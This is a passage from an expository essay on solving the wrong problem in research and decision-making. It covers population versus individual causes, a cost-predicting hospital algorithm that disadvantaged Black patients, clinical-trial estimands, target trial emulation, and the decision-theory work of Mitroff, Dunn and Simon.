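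M. C. Fessey asked what sample justified Hand's claim that much statistical work is misdirected. Hand had none, and his reply did not address the point. His examples, like Kimball's, show that competent people make the error, but not how often. Donald Preece doubted that scientific curiosity always drives researchers. He suggested that their real questions are often how to get a significant result, how to get published and when they will be promoted. He also pointed out that a client is usually a team or committee whose members want different things, and that the statistician then needs to be good at compromise.

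### Who is affected and how many

In public health, "type III error" has a narrower meaning. Schwartz and Carpenter (1999), in *The right answer for the wrong question*, use the term for studies that look for the causes of differences between individuals when the question is about differences between populations or periods. They illustrate the consequences with homelessness, obesity and infant mortality.

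In an invented example, a town has 110 people and 100 homes, each housing one person, so ten people are homeless. Landlords avoid the 20 people who have a drug problem, and 8 of them are homeless, compared with 2 of the other 90. A researcher who compares homeless with housed residents will correctly find that people with a drug problem are 18 times as likely to be homeless. The town then pays for a treatment programme that cures all 20. They can now compete for homes on equal terms, but there are still 110 people and 100 homes, so ten people are still homeless, though probably not the same ten.

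A study confined to this town would not reveal the shortage, however large it was, because everyone there faces it, whether homeless or housed. To see its effect, the researcher has to compare the town with one that has more homes, or with itself before the shortage began. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose had already made the general point in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985). If everyone in a population is equally exposed to a cause, he wrote, the usual comparisons of individuals will fail to detect it and will identify only markers of susceptibility.

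Real towns are less rigid than this one. People can share homes, so personal circumstances affect how many people are homeless as well as who they are. Works in Progress' *Why housing shortages cause homelessness* describes a woman who usually stayed with her boyfriend or her mother, but spent two nights in a shelter after quarrelling with both. The illustration also doesn't show how large the effect of a shortage is in any real city. Community Solutions, an organisation that campaigns against homelessness, states that a lack of affordable housing is the best predictor of homelessness in a community and that mental illness and drug use do not predict it. That fits the example, but a campaigner's summary needs checking against the underlying studies.

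Lu's *International comparisons* applies the same reasoning to workplace injuries. Lu imagines two countries that are identical except that everyone in the first works in unsafe conditions and nobody in the second does. A study within the first country will correctly identify risky behaviour and poor skills as causes of injury. But these are equally common in the second country, so they can't explain why it has fewer injuries. Lu suggests this may be one reason why researchers' attempts to reduce some known risk factors have made little difference. *Learning from Sisyphus* gives an example from nutrition, in which genes and processed food together cause type 2 diabetes. Because almost everyone eats processed food but only some people develop the disease, a researcher might conclude that genes alone are the cause.

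Studying individuals is an error only if the question was about the population. A doctor deciding which patients to screen needs to know who is at risk, and Rose described protecting susceptible individuals as one strategy alongside changing conditions for everyone. The error occurs when a government uses findings about who is at risk to try to reduce the total number of cases. Farley (2016), in *Asking the Right Questions*, complained that despite all the published research on obesity, public health practitioners had until recently found little that helped them define policies.

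### Predicting costs instead of need

Designers of an automated system can make the same mistake when they choose what it should predict. American hospitals, for example, used commercial software to find the patients with the greatest health needs and give them extra help, such as additional appointments and specially assigned nurses. But the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and patients with scores in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically.

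*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, examined the records of one large hospital. The algorithm's scores predicted costs accurately for both Black and white patients. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had poorer access to care, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if the programme had selected equally sick Black and white patients, the share of Black patients among those selected would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

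To test whether the choice of target was to blame, the researchers trained new models on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

It made some sense to use costs, because they are easy to obtain and sick people tend to cost more. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need. Doctors can't diagnose people who never see them, so poor access to care may cause this measure to miss some illness too.

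The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a version that predicted health as well as costs, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, and told the company to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the algorithm did not discriminate.

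## Stating the quantity of interest before the analysis

The hospital software couldn't run until its designers named the quantity it would predict, but a clinical trial can be completed and published without anyone saying exactly what quantity it was meant to estimate. The omission usually concerns patients who stop their treatment or also take another one, like the 22 dropouts in Hand's ulcer trial.

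Drug regulators, who agree on common rules for testing medicines through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), now want companies to close this gap in advance. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1), tells companies to define the estimand first, then design the trial and choose a statistical method to suit it.

### Five attributes

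An estimand in ICH's sense has five attributes, counting as reviewers of trials usually do. Cro, Kahan and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are*, illustrate them with a trial of the drug anakinra for palmoplantar pustulosis, a skin disease of the palms and soles:

- the population: patients with a confirmed diagnosis who meet the trial's entry criteria
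- the treatments compared: anakinra and placebo
- the variable measured for each patient: the change in a severity score after eight weeks
- the summary used to compare the groups: the difference between the two average changes
- the handling of intercurrent events: patients count whether or not they stopped treatment or used other therapies

Intercurrent events are events after treatment starts that affect what a patient's measurements mean or whether they exist. Common ones are stopping the treatment, dying, and taking rescue medication, which doctors give to patients who are not doing well enough on their assigned treatment.

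ICH distinguishes these events from missing data. If a trial ends before a patient's outcome is known, the outcome is missing, and statisticians have methods for handling missing outcomes. If a patient switches to another drug, doctors can still measure her condition, but the measurement now reflects both drugs. Researchers have to decide whether to use that measurement based on the question they want to answer.

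### One trial, five questions

Suppose a trial assigns 100 patients to a drug and 100 to a placebo, with these results (the figures are invented):

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Improved without rescue medication | 60 | 40 |
| Improved with rescue medication | 10 | 30 |
| Did not improve | 30 | 30 |

Two analysts can calculate correctly from the same data and get different results. One counts every improvement and finds 70 in each group, a difference of 0. The other counts rescue medication as failure and finds 60 successes in one group and 40 in the other, a difference of 20 percentage points, which is nearly three standard errors from zero.

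A health service that already supplies the rescue medication, and considers it cheap and safe, may only want to know how many patients will get better. The drug adds nothing to that number. If the rescue medication is a course of steroids that doctors would rather avoid, the 20 points are more informative. But in that figure, a patient who recovers on steroids counts the same as one who never recovers, though she may well consider herself better off.

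ICH calls counting every improvement a *treatment policy* strategy and counting rescue as failure a *composite variable* strategy. It describes three others.

A *hypothetical* strategy asks what would have happened if, for example, no rescue medication had been available, which the trial can't show directly. If rescue medication never prevents anyone from improving, between 60 and 70 patients would have improved on the drug alone and between 40 and 70 on the placebo alone, so the difference could be anywhere from −10 to 30 points. If half of those who improved with rescue medication would have improved without it, the difference is 65 minus 55, or 10 points. The analyst has to get that proportion from outside the data.

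A *while on treatment* strategy uses only the patients' condition before the event. If nobody improved before taking rescue medication, this again gives 60 and 40. A *principal stratum* strategy restricts the question to a type of patient, such as those who would need no rescue medication on either treatment. Nobody can identify these patients, because each patient receives only one treatment. Comparing the patients who actually took no rescue medication doesn't answer the same question, since some of those on the drug would have needed it on placebo.

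ICH considers some of these questions better than others. It accepts that the effect a drug would have had without rescue medication may be important. It is much more doubtful about the effect the drug would have had if patients who stopped because of side effects had kept taking it, since being unable to tolerate a drug may itself be a bad outcome.

When a trial can't reliably estimate the most relevant estimand, ICH suggests that regulators may more readily accept a treatment policy estimand, but recommends also presenting the more relevant estimate with its limitations. This is a cautious version of Tukey's preference for an approximate answer to the right question, since the regulator gets both answers.

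The choice of quantity can substantially change the estimate. Cro and colleagues describe a diabetes trial that compared weekly with daily insulin. The estimated difference in glycated haemoglobin, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.18 percentage points if everyone had followed the regimen and taken no additional treatment, and 0.09 points regardless of what they took. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the example does not show that one regimen was better.

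In a trial of baricitinib for atopic dermatitis, the analysis included every patient but set aside measurements taken after patients stopped treatment or received rescue therapy. The model in effect filled the gaps as if those patients had stayed on treatment without rescue. Because every patient was included, a reader would naturally take the result to apply to routine use. *Investigating estimand considerations in adaptive trials* (Piazza, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) describes a stranger case, a trial of cabazitaxel in men with metastatic prostate cancer. The reported gain in quality of life was for a hypothetical world in which the men's disease never progressed and none of them died.

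### Theory, data and method

Researchers working without randomised trials face a similar choice, and can easily end up describing their aim as a regression coefficient. In *What Is Your Estimand?*, Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021) complain that sociologists take much more care over estimating quantities than defining them. They want researchers to state the central quantity of each analysis in terms that don't depend on any statistical model.

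They define the *theoretical estimand* as the quantity the researcher would calculate if she could see everything, including what would have happened to people in circumstances they never experienced. The *empirical estimand* is a quantity she could calculate from an unlimited amount of the kind of data she can observe. The *estimation strategy* is her method for estimating that quantity from the limited data she has.

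Suppose a researcher wants to know how much more people without a university degree would earn, on average, if they had one. This is her theoretical estimand. She can't observe it, so she plans to compare graduates and non-graduates with the same school grades, then average the differences in earnings over the grades of the non-graduates. This average is her empirical estimand. The two estimands are equal only if graduates and non-graduates with the same grades don't differ in other ways that affect earnings, such as family connections. She can't confirm this from data on grades and earnings, however much she collects.

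Even if the assumption holds, she can still choose a method that answers another question. Take 200 people (the figures are invented):

| | Without a degree | With a degree | Gain in yearly earnings from a degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low grades | 90 | 10 | $10,000 |
| High grades | 50 | 50 | $2,000 |

The average gain for the 140 people without a degree is

(90 × 10,000 + 50 × 2,000)/140 ≈ $7,100

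An ordinary linear regression of earnings on degree and grades gives a single coefficient for the degree. This is also an average of the two gains, but the regression weights each group by its size, times the share with a degree, times the share without. The weights are therefore 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 for low grades and 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 for high grades, and the coefficient is

(9 × 10,000 + 25 × 2,000)/34 ≈ $4,100

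The regression gives most weight to people with high grades, because they are evenly split between graduates and non-graduates. That makes the estimate more precise, but she had asked about people without degrees, most of whom have low grades. If she had started from the coefficient, she would have had nothing to compare the $4,100 with.

### Imagining the trial

Epidemiologists who study treatments using patient records can state the estimand by writing the protocol of a *target trial*, the randomised trial that would answer their question. They then imitate that trial with the records as closely as they can. Miguel Hernán and James Robins put forward this approach in 2016, according to *Implementation of the trial emulation approach in medical research*, a review of studies that used it. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* lists what the protocol should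 cover, including who is eligible, which treatment strategies are compared, how patients are assigned to them, and how long they are followed.

Stating the quantity of interest first changed the answer in a study of chemotherapy after surgery for stage III colon cancer. Doctors disagreed about whether they could safely shorten the treatment, and a large randomised study called IDEA had compared three months with six. *Association of a Shortened Duration of Adjuvant Chemotherapy With Overall Survival* analysed patient records in two ways. A routine analysis suggested that patients who had a shorter course of CAPOX, a standard drug combination, did not survive as long, which contradicted IDEA. An analysis that specified a target trial and emulated it produced estimates consistent with IDEA.

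*Immortal time bias* can arise when an analyst groups patients by how much treatment they completed. A patient can complete six months of chemotherapy only if she lives for six months. A patient who dies in the fifth month therefore counts as having had a short course, even if her doctors had planned a long one.

Suppose that 100 patients start a three-month course and 100 start a six-month course, and that the length makes no difference (the figures are invented, and the early deaths exaggerated). In each group, 10 patients die between the third and sixth months and 20 die later, so 30 per cent die. Now regroup them by the treatment they completed. The 10 early deaths among those who started the long course move to the short group:

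| | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed six months | 90 | 20 | 22% |
| Completed less than six months | 110 | 40 | 36% |

The table correctly shows that patients who completed six months lived longer than those who didn't. But a patient choosing a course on the first day can't choose to be someone who completes it. In the imagined trial, she would be assigned to a plan on that day, and her death would count against that plan whenever it occurred.

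The same bias can make side effects look beneficial, because patients have to live long enough on a drug to develop them. *Target trial emulation to evaluate the effect of immune-related adverse events* examined people with metastatic urothelial cancer whose treatment stimulated the immune system. After the researchers adjusted their analysis to avoid immortal time bias, they no longer found a significant association between immune side effects and better outcomes.

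Specifying a trial does not make the treated and untreated patients alike. Fu (2023), in *Target Trial Emulation to Improve Causal Inference from Observational Data*, warns that researchers still have to measure and adjust for anything that influences both the treatment and the outcome. The colon cancer researchers could check their answer against a randomised study, but people often emulate a trial because running one is impractical. *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data*, a systematic review, found that 38 per cent of the 47 studies that emulated a trial did not specify its protocol, although that step does the most to clarify the question.

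### How often trials state an estimand

Most published trials don't state an estimand, the quantity they aim to estimate. *Estimands in published protocols of randomised trials* (Kahan, Morris and colleagues, 2021) examined 50 protocols published in October 2020, and Cro and colleagues examined 255 trials published in six leading medical journals the same year. *Defining estimands in anaesthesia clinical trials* (Siriwardena, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed trials published up to June 2024. *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials* (Bi, Copas and Kahan, 2026) reviewed trials that assign whole groups, such as clinics or schools, to a treatment. Piazza and colleagues looked at plans for adaptive trials, which allow planned changes after the trial has started.

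| Review | Sample | Stated all five attributes | Reviewers could work out the estimand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 50 protocols, 2020 | 0 | 26% |
| Cro and colleagues | 255 trials, 2020 | 0 | 46% |
| Siriwardena and colleagues | 139 anaesthesia trials, 2020–2024 | 0 | 19% |
| Bi and colleagues | 73 cluster trials, 2023–2024 | 0 | 49% |
| Piazza and colleagues | 146 adaptive trial plans, 2023 | 3 (2%) | Not assessed |

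The figures in the last column are generous, because the reviewers include statisticians who specialise in estimands. They also depend on what the reviewers look for. Bi and colleagues' figure fell from 49 to 21 per cent when they added choices that arise only in cluster trials, such as whether to give equal weight to each patient or each clinic. If a treatment helps 10 per cent of patients in a clinic of 100 and nobody in a clinic of 900, its average effect is 1 percentage point when patients are weighted equally and 5 points when clinics are. The *CRT-Estimands Framework* (2026), published in May, extends ICH's addendum to cluster trials.

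The 2020 reviews are better read as a baseline than as evidence that ICH has failed, because researchers had planned many of the trials before ICH finished the addendum. ICH's rules are also aimed mainly at drug companies, whereas academic and other non-commercial bodies sponsored most of the trials in Cro's and Piazza's samples. Among Piazza's adaptive trials, 2 of 10 with a commercial sponsor at least partly described an estimand, compared with 3 of 120 with an academic or non-profit sponsor. These numbers are too small to support much, but the difference is in the expected direction.

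*Are estimands being correctly used?* (Clark, Wicentowski and colleagues, 2025) examined unpublished protocols submitted for ethical review in the United Kingdom. Before ICH released its draft guidance on estimands in 2017, about 0.1 per cent of applications described an estimand. In the year after the final version, 2.1 per cent did, nearly all of them from industry. However, the proportion that defined the estimand correctly hardly changed. Of the 81 protocols, 35 defined the population as the patients who would be in the analysis instead of the patients the question was about. Five protocols concerned what would have happened without rescue medication, but none of them explained how that situation would come about.

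### What a clear question can't settle

Someone can precisely specify the wrong quantity. The building manager could specify weekday passengers as her population, the old and new control systems as her treatments, the wait in seconds as her variable, and the difference in average waits as her summary. She could also decide how to count people who give up and take the stairs. Her estimand would then be complete and her analysis could match it exactly, but neither would address the tenants' actual problem, which is boredom.

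Clark and colleagues could check whether a protocol defined its estimand correctly, but not whether the estimand matched the question the investigators meant to ask. ICH addresses, to some extent, the separate issue of whether a question is worth asking, as with its doubts about patients who stop treatment because of side effects, but it bases those doubts on clinical judgment. The five attributes only make it easier to see where that judgment applies.

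Defenders of estimands can reply that people can't object to a study's question unless they know what it is. *Eliminating Ambiguous Treatment Effects Using Estimands* argues that readers need to know what a study is estimating, and that a description of its methods often doesn't tell them. Members of the public who advised Cro and colleagues were surprised that a trial's question could be unclear, and wanted the question reported next to the results.

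Stating the quantity of interest first helps when the mistake lies in one of its attributes. A patient who reads that rescue medication counts as failure can disagree. In the invented town with too few homes, a researcher specifying the treatment would have to choose between curing one person of a drug problem and curing all 20. Readers could then object if she had studied the first and the town was planning the second.

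The reply is weaker for the bored tenants. Someone who reads "wait in seconds" might think of boredom, but only if she has her own idea of why people complain. She would also have to raise it before the trial starts to affect the design, and a reader of the published results is too late. So far, few published trials have stated an estimand that readers could object to.

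## Choosing the problem as part of the decision

An investigator who states an estimand has already chosen a question. In the 1970s, Ian Mitroff and several colleagues tried to include that choice in decision theory, the formal study of how to choose among options with uncertain results. They wanted to treat solving the wrong problem as an error with a probability, like Type I and Type II errors.

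### The parts of a decision problem

In Mitroff's definition, which Dunn adopts, a decision problem has five parts: a decision maker, her options, the states of the world she can't control, the outcome of each option in each state, and her preferences among the outcomes. The problem is well structured if she knows how these are related or can at least assign probabilities, from past frequencies or her own judgment.

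Suppose ten tenants are threatening to leave the building, and the manager wants to keep as many as she can. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that they mind losing time and a 70 per cent chance that they are bored (the figures are invented):

| Option | Tenants kept if they mind losing time (30%) | Tenants kept if they are bored (70%) | Expected number kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| New control system | 8 | 2 | 3.8 |
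| Mirrors | 1 | 9 | 6.6 |

She should put up the mirrors. But she could have got any of the five parts wrong and still done the arithmetic perfectly:

- Options: if nobody suggests mirrors, the control system wins by default.
- States: if she never thinks of boredom, she looks only at the first column and buys the control system, which wins by 8 to 1.
- Outcomes: if she records seconds saved instead of tenants kept, mirrors score zero in both columns.
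- Preferences: she counts every tenant equally, though one of them may rent half the building.
- Decision maker: staggered starting hours might work better than either option, but the firms in the building set those hours, and she doesn't.

When a group has to decide, its preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose one tenant ranks faster elevators first, then mirrors, then staggered hours. A second ranks mirrors first, then staggered hours, then faster elevators, and a third ranks staggered hours first, then faster elevators, then mirrors. By two votes to one, they prefer faster elevators to mirrors, mirrors to staggered hours, and staggered hours to faster elevators. Dunn treats such cycles as a mark of an ill-structured problem, because the group has no best option for an analyst to find.

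### Two definitions of the error

Mitroff and Featheringham defined the error of the third kind both as the probability of having solved the wrong problem and as the choice of the wrong problem representation, their term for a formulation.

Mitroff and Featheringham used "error of the third kind" for both an event and a probability. Statisticians use separate terms, calling the event a Type I error and its probability the significance level. The two definitions fit together best if the error is choosing the wrong formulation and going on to solve it, and the probability is the chance of doing so.

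To calculate it, they proposed comparing the value of a problem state across a set of basic representations. In the elevator story, the state might be a lobby with mirrors, which is worth a great deal if the problem is the complaints and nothing if the problem is the length of the wait. Someone has to draw up the set of representations before the calculation can start.

*Dialectical Decision Theory*, which Mitroff wrote with Betz in 1972, had already suggested how to explore the possible problems. Ordinary decision theory uses lotteries, gambles with stated chances and prizes, to measure how much a person values an outcome. Mitroff and Betz wanted debate between opposed positions to be just as basic to choosing a problem. They argued that no other existing method both used conflicts over values productively and made the range of problems considered at least minimally complete.

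The claim about completeness is doubtful. In *Psychological Assumptions, Experimentation, and Real World Problems*, Mitroff and Bonoma (1978) later described the opposed assumptions in such a debate as contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false. For example, "most of the complaints are about lost time" and "most of the complaints are about boredom" are both false if most of the tenants are complaining about the crowd in the lobby. A debate between those two positions could be excellent and still miss the problem.

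### The wrong experiment

Mitroff and Bonoma applied the error to research, where it becomes the probability of conducting the "wrong" experiment when one should have conducted the "right" one. Their argument starts from Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science. On the simple view of testing, a hypothesis H implies an observation O, the researcher fails to observe O, and she concludes that H is false. Duhem pointed out that nobody tests a hypothesis on its own. The reasoning is really:

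- if H and the background assumptions A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on are all true, then O
- not O
- therefore at least one of H, A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on is false

Suppose the manager believes that long waits cause the complaints, and predicts that the new control system will reduce complaints by shortening waits. If complaints don't fall, she may have been wrong about the cause, but she also assumed that tenants would notice a wait three seconds shorter, that her staff would record complaints as they did before, and that nothing else would start to annoy people. She can't know from the result alone which of these beliefs to give up.

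According to Mitroff and Bonoma, Duhem also held that a scientist may keep defending a hypothesis until critics show that no plausible extra assumption would reconcile it with the data. Mitroff and Bonoma suspected that scientists more often drop a hypothesis because of pressure from colleagues or a lack of funding. From the philosopher Paul Feyerabend they took the idea that researchers' theories determine which data they collect, so the data may confirm a theory that they ought to challenge. For example, a manager who thinks long waits are the problem will collect data on waiting times.

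Mitroff and Bonoma concluded that the usual checks on a study come too late. Before anyone asks whether the groups were comparable or the sample was large enough, the researcher has already chosen a theoretical perspective, the variables, the subjects, how to collect data and what will count as an observation. They called defining the problem strategic and controlling Type I and Type II errors tactical.

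In their example, the administrator of a state mental health programme has firm figures showing that community services keep out of hospital 10 per cent of the patients he would otherwise expect there, and cost less per patient. But a great many of the patients relapse, and critics say the care is poorer than in the state's own facilities. He will expand the services if he assumes they are cheap and effective, and improve or close them if he assumes they are cheap but ineffective. Both assumptions fit his figures. More figures on admissions and costs wouldn't help him choose between them, but a study of how the patients fare probably would.

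Duhem's argument applies to every experiment, so nobody can use it to pick out the wrong ones. It also covers two kinds of mistake. If the manager's stopwatch runs slow, she is relying on a false background assumption and gets a wrong answer to the question she meant to ask. She can find this out by checking the stopwatch against a clock. If she falsely assumes that tenants care about waiting time, she may get a right answer to a question that doesn't matter to them. Only the second mistake is a wrong-problem error, but Mitroff and Bonoma's "wrong experiment" could refer to either.

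### A probability of what?

Anyone who puts a probability on having the wrong problem needs to say what the possibilities are, who is judging, and when.

The probabilities of a list of formulations add up to 100 per cent only if exactly one of them is right. Dunn describes three accounts of industrial pollution. In one, owners pollute because they want profits. In another, managers pollute because they want promotion, which would explain why socialist countries without private owners had equally severe pollution. In the third, firms are satisfying consumers who want powerful cars and air travel. All three may be partly true, so it makes little sense to call them 50, 30 and 20 per cent likely to be the right formulation. An analyst could instead ask which account would lead to the best policy. That question normally has one answer, but somebody has to decide what "best" means.

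In Mitroff and Bonoma's procedure, the probability measures the decision maker's own belief. She listens to the debate, puts numbers on her reactions to each side's assumptions, and uses those numbers to calculate how strongly she believes that one viewpoint is false, given that she originally believed the other was true. Mitroff and Bonoma called the resulting criterion "objective", in quotation marks, and acknowledged that its inputs come from her own feelings and beliefs. They noted that debate can't change the probabilities of people who are completely committed to one side, so they expected it to help uncommitted listeners most.

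Choosing the right problem looks easier in hindsight than it was at the time. Ganzel, reviewing one of Mitroff's books for Training magazine, accused him of relying on hindsight. Make-A-Wish, a charity for seriously ill children, had faced fierce press coverage after granting a boy's wish to hunt a bear. Mitroff thought the right problem was how to help the boy photograph a bear. Ganzel replied that the boy wanted to hunt, that the hunt was legal and that the public was divided, so the charity's mistake was less obvious than Mitroff claimed. They disagree about whether hunting for sport is acceptable, and they can't resolve that disagreement by calculating a probability.

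*A New Approach to Risk* (Bea, Mitroff and colleagues, 2009) is the most concrete attempt to quantify the error. It argues that engineers leave out people and organisations when they calculate the risk of a disaster. One of its cases is Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform destroyed by fires and explosions. According to the paper, investigators traced at least 80 per cent of the causes to human, organisational and institutional failings. Staff on connected platforms noticed the pressure falling in the pipelines and, because their organisations were pushing them to catch up on production, sent more oil and gas towards the fire.

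They write the chance that a system fails as the sum of three terms:

- the chance of a technical failure when human factors are at work, times the chance that they are
- the chance of a technical failure without human factors, times the chance that there are none
- the chance of a failure caused directly by human factors when they are at work, times the chance that they are

*A New Approach to Risk* defines the error of the third kind as the probability that an analyst's formula contains only the first two terms. This definition identifies the mistake exactly, but it covers only one omission, which the researchers already knew about. They give no method for estimating how often analysts make it. Their sum also counts a disaster twice if technical and human failures both occur, although they describe the two as strongly linked.

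### Matching the method to the problem

Dunn complains that people usually define the Type III error vaguely, as solving the "wrong" or "less appropriate" problem. He tries to sharpen the definition with his congruence principle. A first-order problem is a single definite formulation, which analysts can tackle with methods such as cost-benefit analysis or linear programming. A second-order problem is what to do about a collection of competing formulations, and it requires methods that generate goals, options and possible causes. These include brainstorming and Dunn's own boundary analysis, which collects formulations from the people concerned until new ones stop appearing. Dunn then defines a Type III error as solving the wrong problem by using a method that doesn't fit the problem's order.

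This lets a critic check whether the method suits the problem without knowing which formulation is right. If residents along the Florida canals disagree about who should pay and how clean the water must be, the critic can object to an analyst beginning with a regression.

However, the definition still contains the words "wrong problem", and the error can occur without a mismatch. In Kimball's neutron case, the statistician used regression on a problem it could solve, but went wrong because he misunderstood the doses. Brainstorming suited the elevator complaints, but the manager's staff could still have decided to repaint the doors. An analyst also has to know a problem's level before she can match a method to it. For Dunn, undiscovered formulations are part of what makes a problem ill structured, so an analyst who has heard only one formulation can't tell whether everyone agrees with it or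 whether she has talked to too few people.

Dunn also separates the two levels too strictly. He cites a rule from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* that whatever involves all of a collection must not be one of the collection. He is right that cost-benefit analysis can't produce a list of formulations. But once an analyst has a list, she can choose from it by comparing expected values, which is an ordinary first-order method.

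### What a check is worth

Suppose an analyst has two formulations of a problem and time to solve only one. She thinks A is right with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Solving the right one is worth 100, and solving the wrong one is worth nothing. If she starts work on A at once, her expected value is 60 and she has a 40 per cent chance of solving the wrong problem.

She could first carry out a check, perhaps a few days of interviews, that costs 10 and points to the right formulation 80 per cent of the time, whichever that is. The possibilities are:

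| | Check points to A | Check points to B |
|---|---|---|
| A is right | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |
| B is right | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |

In each column, the formulation the check points to is more likely, so she should follow the check. She then solves the right problem with probability 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.80, and her expected value is 80 − 10 = 70. The check raises her expected value by 10 and halves her chance of solving the wrong problem.

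Now suppose she starts out with a probability of 0.85 for A. Even if the check points to B, A is still more likely to be right, by 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 to 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12, so she will work on A whatever the result. Running the check would only lower her expected value from 85 to 75. It is worth running only if her confidence in the leading formulation is below 70 per cent. Between 70 and 80 per cent it would sometimes change her mind, but not often enough to be worthwhile. An analyst who feels 85 per cent sure when 60 per cent would be justified will skip the check and give up an expected gain of 10.

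This assumes that either A or B is right. Suppose instead that there is a 30 per cent chance that neither is, and that the ratio between A's and B's probabilities stays the same, which makes them 0.42 and 0.28. Without the check, the analyst's expected value is 42. With it, she solves the right problem with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and her expected value is 56 − 10 = 46. The gain from the check falls from 10 to 4, and it disappears if the chance that neither is right reaches 50 per cent.

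She might then do better to look for other formulations. Suppose a search also costs 10 and, when neither A nor B is right, she finds and recognises the right formulation half the time. Searching adds 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15 to her expected value, a net gain of 5 after the cost of the search.

### When the list is wrong

The analyst has now solved a decision problem about which problem to solve, and she had to formulate that one too. Her list may be incomplete, she may have asked about the wrong things in her interviews, and the value of 100 may be what the solution is worth only to her employer. The regress objection is that to examine these choices she would need another list of possibilities, which could also be wrong. Duhem's argument leads to the same difficulty, because an experiment to test one background assumption relies on others.

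In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) called public policy problems "wicked", as opposed to the "tame" problems that science has developed to deal with. In their view, policy problems "cannot be definitively described", and a society whose members hold different values has no undisputed public good against which to judge a solution. If they are right, nobody can complete the list of formulations for such a problem, so any estimate of the chance that the right one is missing, such as 30 per cent, is a guess.

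The regress objection is a good reason to doubt that a wrong-problem error has one true probability that an analyst could calculate as she calculates a significance level. But checking can still be useful. In the first version of the illustration, the check is worth doing whenever the chance that both formulations are wrong is below 50 per cent, so the analyst needs neither a complete list of formulations nor an exact probability. She can sensibly stop when another round of questions seems unlikely to change what she does, though she may misjudge when that is.

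### Simon's case for ordinary methods

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought that ill-structured problems were less special than people supposed. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), he concluded that the problem-solving programs of his day would not need fundamentally new methods to deal with them.

Simon began with the strictest requirements for a well-structured problem, including a definite test for any proposed solution and a way to represent everything the solver might consider. Hardly any real problem meets them. Even a chess player can't calculate the best move, so she roughly estimates how good each position is and must think again after every reply. He wrote that it was only a slight exaggeration to say that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that someone has formalised for a solver.

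He used the example of an architect designing a house to explain how a solver copes. She starts with a budget and a few of the client's needs. As she thinks about the house, she remembers that it needs heating, which reminds her to look up the lowest outdoor temperature and how much heat the walls will lose. At any moment she is working on a small, well-structured problem, but that problem changes as she finds new requirements in her memory and her drawings.

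Simon found the same pattern in Sir Oswyn Murray's account of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. The First Sea Lord and his staff specified the speed, range, weapons and armour they wanted. About fourteen departments then worked out the details, each with its own fairly well-structured task, and dealt with their conflicts in round-table conferences.

Simon argued that ill-structured problems do not need a new kind of method. He reported his colleague Allen Newell's view that only "weak" methods were available for these problems, and said that he would not prejudge whether the methods were weak or strong. Dunn is wrong to write that Simon conceded that these problems may need methods of a second type.

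Simon makes a good case that a solver can start work without a complete formulation, but she may still arrive at the wrong one. He admitted that designers who work piece by piece tend to neglect the connections between the pieces, that some relevant requirements may never come to mind, and that people fit new information to the formulations they already have. The elevator engineers could have followed his whole procedure, recalling motors, cables and control systems as they went, and never thought of boredom. In Murray's account, the First Sea Lord begins with the features he wants a battleship to have, and nobody asks whether the navy needs one.

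### Wrong problems chosen on purpose

The manager and the analyst both want to find the right problem, but others may not want them to. In *Dirty Rotten Strategies*, Mitroff and Silvers (2009) used "Type Three Error" only for solving the wrong problem unintentionally, and called doing so intentionally a "Type Four Error".

Resilience's *Ethics, Epistemology and “Dirty Rotten Strategies”* (2010), a sympathetic review, describes how Mitroff and Silvers applied the distinction to American health care. They argued that providing the best medical care for people who can afford it is a different problem from providing the best health care for all Americans. A planner who honestly confuses the two makes a Type Three Error. Mitroff and Silvers accused insurers, the American Medical Association and other powerful interests of a Type Four Error, for trying to persuade the public that the problem worth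 solving was how to maximise profits at the public's expense.

The same formulation can be an honest mistake or a deliberate one, so a critic who alleges a Type Four Error needs evidence of intent as well as evidence that the problem is the wrong one. Even evidence that the problem is wrong is hard to get. According to the publisher's description of the book, Mitroff and Silvers believed people can never be sure they are working on the wrong problem, though certain signals can alert them. "Error" is also an odd word for what the insurers are accused of. An insurer that wants higher profits has chosen the right problem for itself, and the public makes the mistake when it adopts that problem as its own.

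A check can also be worse than useless if the person doing it has a stake in the result. Suppose the analyst who gives A a probability of 0.6 hires a consultant to do her check, and he stands to profit if she works on A. He reports that A is right whatever he finds. She pays 10 for the check and works on A, as she would have done anyway, so her expected value falls from 60 to 50. If she also believes that he is right 80 per cent of the time, she will feel 86 per cent sure of A.

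## Collecting rival formulations before choosing one

An analyst can only check the formulations she has thought of. She can usually get more by asking other people, but that takes time, so it helps to know how many she is likely to miss on her own.

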